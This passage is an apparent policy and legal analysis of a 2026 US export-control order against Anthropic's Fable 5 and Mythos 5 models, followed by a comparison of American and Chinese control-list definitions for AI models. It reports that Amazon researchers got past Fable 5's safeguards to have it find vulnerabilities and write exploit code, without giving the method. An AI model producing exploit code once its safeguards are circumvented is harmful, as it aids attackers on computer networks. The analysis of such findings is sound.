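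Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) described a failed attempt to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official thought the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

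The is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic employees in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

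Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models remained available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a likely "misunderstanding".

### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick relaxed the requirement in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach someone else. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable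 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse. The company found that the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. In his letter, according to DW, Lutnick cited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks as a reason for lifting the restrictions.

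Anthropic therefore ended up making commitments much like those in the supposedly voluntary system. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told lawmakers at a congressional hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process (S&P Global, 2026).

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The two sides gave very different accounts of what the Amazon researchers had found. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and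 Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments.

Anthropic considered the findings minor. It tested eight other models, including older and smaller Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, on the one vulnerability for which Fable 5 had written exploit code. All eight could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 did not deny a foreign intelligence service this ability.

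Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for other testers to check, and the government published no competing results. The tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported, which is a stronger point in the government's favour. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a more complete bypass could have been serious. Anthropic knew of no such bypass but expected someone to find one eventually.

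That concern would have justified restricting American users too, since American criminals can also attack computer networks. *The Anthropic episode*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, suggests that the order singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

### The legal grounds in the letter

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

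Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence activities the models might assist. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that the government used a rule about a few countries to restrict people from every country. The order required a licence for a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 in Toronto as well as for a Russian intelligence officer.

The government could argue that Anthropic had no way to tell Chinese and Russian users from others. An intelligence officer can route an internet connection through Canada and pay with someone else's card, so a requirement limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade. This is a reasonable argument for strict identity checks, and possibly for a short suspension while a company sets them up. It is a less convincing argument for covering Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify. Mayer Brown's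 lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), signed by four House members from both parties, also questioned the procedure. The lawmakers asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, and cited a provision they read as requiring both before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether freely available models had the same abilities and whether officials had tested every developer's models in the same way.

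Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and argued that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. His argument is fairly strong on the military intelligence ground, because the regulation lets the bureau inform a company directly, but his reported remarks do not address the provision on emerging technologies. The government might claim that an interim control can come before the full process, but a court could ask why the government had not at least begun that process.

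### Is access to a model an export?

The US regulatory definition of an export includes sending or taking an item out of the country. The regulations also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable 5 subscriber never obtains the weights or source code, so the government has to show that using a model is enough to count as an export.

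The bureau's past statements make this difficult. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release because the technology has not been revealed. Many companies built their cloud businesses around this interpretation.

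The government might reply that access can reveal a model through distillation, in which someone sends it a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If sharing object code is not a release, even though source code can be reconstructed from it, access to a model probably should not be one just because the model can be distilled. The comparison is weaker for users outside the United States, because sending them object code can be an ordinary export, but a Fable 5 subscriber does not receive any object code.

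Critics also point to the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let the bureau control remote access separately from exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of the internet or a cloud service to access a controlled item from another location. Mayer Brown's lawyers infer that the bureau did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, for example, describes the bill as clarifying the bureau's authority. IAPS is mainly concerned with rented chips and considers the Senate's version too narrow even for those.

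The government could instead treat the model's answers as the exports, and would then not have to show that access releases the model. Rozenshtein considers this arguable for answers that help with cyberattacks. But the letter named the models and did not mention their answers. To justify a ban on all access, officials would also need to show that the safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, the point on which they and Anthropic disagreed.

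The government's case is strongest for the few foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Even the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. But a control limited to those employees would not have applied to ordinary subscribers, and Rozenshtein notes that it might have excluded researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

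### Is the model itself a controllable item?

An is-informed letter can apply to an unlisted item, but the item must be a commodity, software or technology that the export regulations cover. Mayer Brown's lawyers believe that the order may be the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. The US definition of technology, like the EU's, includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

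Technology must also relate to another item, and the letter did not identify one. The government could have named software for cyberattacks, but then it would have had to explain why the whole model, which also writes essays and tax software, was necessary for that purpose. Classifying the model as software would avoid this problem, but a foreigner's use of the model in the United States would still not be a deemed export, because the user does not receive its source code.

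Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for software that its owner has widely disseminated, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes as a plausible defence. But this would be awkward to combine with the argument that letting people use a model does not release it, because letting millions of people use it would then not obviously disseminate it either.

No court has resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its service on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, arguing in its complaint that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

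### Why the government did not use a list entry

The government has not publicly explained why it chose a letter over a list entry. One reason is that it had no suitable entry, since it had abandoned the 2025 entry for model weights. Restoring that entry would not have been enough, because subscribers do not receive the weights.

Officials could have written a new list entry. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary category that the bureau used for geospatial imagery software in 2020, which would have shown other developers which abilities concerned the government. But the bureau would first have needed technical parameters that distinguished Fable 5 from the models it did not want to control. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether the bypass revealed anything unusual. Wassenaar members would face the same difficulty, and would also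 have to persuade one another.

A list entry would also have applied to every company with a similar model. A letter let the government act against one developer without stopping sales by the rest, and Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Critics saw singling out one developer as the order's main fault. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Some commentators suspected that officials were targeting Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, but told a Republican critic that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national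 security.

A European government would have found it harder to issue the same order under its catch-all powers. Article 4 lets officials inform a single company that an unlisted item needs a licence, much as an American letter does, but it does not cover items used for hacking by a foreign intelligence service. France, for example, would probably have to adopt a national control on public security grounds to restrict a French model for that reason.

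## How the United States and China defined AI models in control lists

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a control list entry for AI models in January 2025 and announced the entry's withdrawal four months later, more than a year before the department sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. The Chinese government proposed its own entries in October 2026. Both governments described the models directly, so an exporter would not have to determine whether a model was specially designed for a weapon. They chose the same training compute threshold but disagreed about whether a company needs permission to publish a model.

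### The American entry for model weights

The American entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also tightened controls on AI chips.

The E in the code marks a technology entry, so the bureau had classified weights as technology, even though the same rule describes AI models as software programs. The Wassenaar and EU lists leave open whether weights are technology. Because the entry named weights, an official would not have had to identify which part of a model was "peculiarly responsible" for another listed item's performance.

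The bureau chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A thief can also copy them and send them anywhere immediately.

The bureau's concerns included military and intelligence uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and help with weapons of mass destruction. As an example of the last, it described a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives non-experts laboratory instructions and helps them troubleshoot. But specialised chemistry and biology models usually take much less compute than the leading general-purpose models, so most of them would have fallen well below the entry's threshold.

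An American developer would have needed a licence to send listed weights to any customer in any country. The bureau argued that someone could steal or divert a model even from a trustworthy company in an allied country. Officials would have judged each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient agreed to.

The rule made an exception to this requirement for companies located and headquartered in the United States or 18 partner economies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. It also used the entry to set a condition on chip exports. A foreign company that bought advanced chips under the exception had to certify that it would not rent customers from outside this group enough computing power to train a 4E091 model, unless the bureau agreed.

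### What the American rule left free

The Bureau of Industry and Security required no licence for open-weight models, which it described as consistent with its general practice. A developer could have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. This was probably a small loophole for commercial developers, since few would give away a product that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption mattered more to anyone worried about the most capable open-weight models, because the rule left those models unrestricted.

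The rule also added no restrictions on using models through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The bureau wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting people abroad continue to use the models. It accepted that American developers might need to keep copies in foreign data centres to serve those users well. The June 2026 order, by contrast, cut off users who had never received any weights.

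### The withdrawal of 4E091

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. It formally did so only on 19 November 2026, in the interim rule that also restricts remote access to chips. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as that interim rule is titled, confirms that the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

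According to its opening summary, the November rule rescinds the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips "and other regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule". The summary does not name 4E091, but the entry was one of those changes, so it is almost certainly no longer on the American list. It was probably still formally on the list when the department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, a year after disowning the entry.

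The Bureau of Industry and Security now concentrates on hardware. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The bureau also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. These controls can make it harder for a Chinese company to train its own model, but they do not stop an American company from sending one a trained model.

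The 4E091 entry is good evidence that officials can write a definition of an AI model. But no exporter ever had to classify a model under it, so it provides little evidence of how well officials could have enforced that definition.

### China's export catalogue

China controls some exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, which is separate from its list of dual-use items. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. The catalogue included some AI technology before 2026. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the responsible ministries added some speech technology used in AI interfaces and technology for recommending content based on users' data.

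The catalogue has always covered more than weapons. In July 2025 the ministries added technologies for making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. In the same revision they removed controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques. An AI model could therefore be listed for its commercial value, without the link to military capabilities that Wassenaar's criteria require.

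On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. As of early December, no final version is known to have been issued, so the definitions could still change.

Under the proposed revision, the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The commerce ministry's spokesperson described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country in an interview published by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents the proposal as part of China's competition with the United States. Both descriptions can be true, since the ministries revise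 the catalogue regularly and could also have chosen these technologies with the United States in mind.

### Three tests for a large model

The technical limits are in an annex to the announcement. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
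- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model is controlled if it meets any one of the tests. Efficiency gains quickly erode a compute threshold, but a developer could not escape the control just by training more efficiently, because the model would also have to be small enough and rank low enough to avoid meeting the other tests.

The second test is the easiest to enforce because an official needs only a copy of the model. But size is only a rough guide to ability. Rong notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but, with 1.6 trillion weights, falls below the limit. A developer could also stay under the limit by designing a model with 1.9 trillion weights, probably with little loss of performance.

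The ranking test would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro if the developer had not already published it. The test also stays up to date however quickly the field advances, because there are always ten models in the top ten. But exporters need to know whose ranking counts, and rankings differ according to the tasks they include. A model could also drop out of the top ten because a foreign competitor released a better one, and its developer might then no longer need a licence even though the model was just as dangerous as before.

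Such a test would be hard to reconcile with Wassenaar's requirement for a clear and objective specification. A government might meet that requirement by naming one ranking and a fixed date, but the entry would then become outdated like any other.

### Agents, training data and hacking tools

The draft also covers agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Rong describes limits for three abilities, any one of which would make an agent's technology restricted.

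| Ability | Minimum scale | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A chain of 20 subtasks | 80% accuracy in dividing up the task; 90% success on subtasks |
| Coordination | 60 agents working at once | No more than twice a single agent's completion time; 85% consistency |
| Tool use | 200 third-party tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; 90% success when combining at least three |

These are measured capabilities, so exporters would need to know which tasks to test. An agent that just met the planning limit might not be very reliable. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each of 20 subtasks and could not retry, it would complete the whole chain only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). The same agent might do far better on easier subtasks, so two laboratories using different subtasks could classify it differently without either making a mistake.

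Some of the proposed controls depend on purpose or data as well as performance. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agent technology used specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also prohibit exports of models that their developers trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restrict those trained on "important data". Both terms are legal categories for data that matters to national security or major public interests. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the data rules apply to models of any size.

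A data rule of this kind can cover a small, specialised model that falls far below any compute limit, which 4E091 could not do. But the rule mainly protects Chinese secrets, and a model trained entirely on published foreign research about nerve agents might contain none of China's core or important data.

Two of the proposed entries concern hacking. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and changing its form, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems as a reason for the prohibition, according to CCTV News. These entries match the abilities that worried American officials about Claude Fable 5 more closely than the compute threshold does. They could also affect defenders, as Wassenaar's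 intrusion software entries did.

### Publishing a model under the Chinese draft

The ministries exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Rong therefore expects the draft to have little effect on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though both have more than 2 trillion weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but is closed, so the exclusion would not apply to it.

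Releases of new open-source AI technology, including models not yet published, would qualify for an automatic licence, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. The developer would have to apply, but the ministry expects approval to follow almost immediately. Under the regimes' lists, it is unclear whether such a release is an export at all.

An automatic licence will not stop many releases, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source AI. But the licensing requirement would give officials notice before a company published a powerful model. If the government later decided that some releases were too dangerous, it could use the existing licensing procedure and make approval less automatic. The American entry gave officials no comparable way to intervene before publication.

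### Remote access and copies abroad

The Chinese draft's controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. CCTV News reports the spokesperson as saying that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model locally abroad, for example on a foreign customer's servers. The spokesperson also said that the company could qualify for an automatic licence if it used its own cloud servers there or another arrangement with relatively controllable risks, and that it would not need a licence to offer the model through an API, an app, a website or software that runs as an online service.

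The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. Exporting these versions still sends weights abroad, so the exemption does not follow from the ministry's general test. Officials probably consider the smaller models less sensitive. The definition of "lightweight" will matter to developers, because a compressed model can keep much of the original's ability and a powerful personal computer can run larger models than a phone can.

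The API exemption leaves the same gap as 4E091 did, since a foreign customer can misuse or distil a model without obtaining its weights.

### The registration duty

Since 16 October 2026, the announcement has required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology falls within the draft definitions.

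According to Announcement No. 48, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity become its owner or actual controller. The ministry can add other cases. On the registration form, companies state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The announcement does not describe a licence or an approval decision.

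The rule on foreign control covers transactions even if no file has to cross a border. Rong connects the new policy to Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. The American company Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and the Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026. A control on shipments of weights could easily fail to cover such a sale, because the buyer acquires the company that already has the weights.

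The first registrations did not prevent exports. Yuyuan Tantian reports that by 23 October DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account has an interest in reassuring companies, but its report names the developers and is specific enough that they could deny it if it were wrong. The report also suggests that officials expect a company to register before publishing new technology, even though they exclude technology that is already public.

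### The two definitions side by side

| | United States: 4E091 | China: October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Weights of closed models | Core technology of large models; separate entries for agents and other AI technology |
| Threshold for large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations | At least 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion weights or a global top-ten position; separate rules for sensitive training data |
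| Open weights | No licence | Outside the control if already public; automatic licence for new releases |
| Remote access | No new restrictions | Outside the control |
| Weights on servers abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies in the United States and 18 partner economies | Licence, which can be automatic for a developer's own cloud |
| Legal status | Published January 2025; never enforced; rule formally rescinded November 2026 | Not known to be final; temporary registration duty in force |

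Suppose an American and a Chinese company own identical closed models, each with 2.4 trillion weights. To save computing power, each model uses only 80 billion weights per token, and the usual estimate of training compute counts only those. Training each model on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither model ranks in the global top ten, and neither company used sensitive data.

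This model uses less than a fifth of the compute in the American threshold, so the American company would not have needed a licence under 4E091. The Chinese company would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, because the model has more than 2 trillion weights.

Now suppose that each company trains a successor of the same size with six times as much compute, about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the compute limit in both countries. The table shows what each company would have to do if its government's definition were in force.

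| Way of supplying the successor | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weights to a Brazilian bank | Apply for a licence | Apply for a licence |
| Send the weights to a German bank | Use the exception if the conditions are met | Apply for a licence |
| Run the model on the company's own servers in Germany | Use the exception if the conditions are met | Apply for a licence, possibly an automatic one |
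| Sell access through an API | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publish the weights | Nothing | Apply for an automatic licence |

### Could the two definitions become one?

The United States and China both wanted to require a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to most foreign customers, and neither wanted to require one for ordinary API access. A control list entry limited to these points of agreement would be short, and an exporter could apply it using its training records.

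The shared figure of 10²⁶ operations does not necessarily mean that the two governments agree on which models are dangerous. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. China's commerce ministry says that it considered common international practice when it prepared the draft, so its officials may have borrowed the figure because it was a familiar and convenient round number.

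The two governments also had different aims. American officials wanted to keep the strongest models away from certain countries while partners continued to benefit. The Chinese draft also protects sensitive data and Chinese ownership of technology. It offers easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, for purposes such as building AI skills in developing countries. If the two governments negotiated a common entry, they could perhaps agree on the compute limit quickly but disagree for years about which countries should receive licences.

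Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would not have to settle that second question, because each member decides on its own exporters' applications. They could agree on the definition alone. They would probably have to leave out China's data categories, which depend on Chinese law, and either drop the ranking test or make it much more precise.

Neither definition came from a multilateral regime. China is not a member of Wassenaar, and no public record shows that the United States proposed 4E091 there. The American exception also gave allies little reason to write similar entries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not ask the 18 partners to control model weights themselves. It chose them for their measures against diversion and the likelihood that their companies would use AI to advance shared interests. In its September 2024 rule on quantum computers and other technologies, the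 bureau had instead rewarded countries for adopting matching controls.

National governments can write definitions quickly. Yuyuan Tantian reports that Chinese officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and adjusted some of the AI limits over the following months as the technology changed. They published it in at most ten months, whereas Wassenaar can take up to three years to add a technology. National governments can also abandon definitions quickly. The American bureau dropped 4E091 without consulting any partner government that might have copied it.
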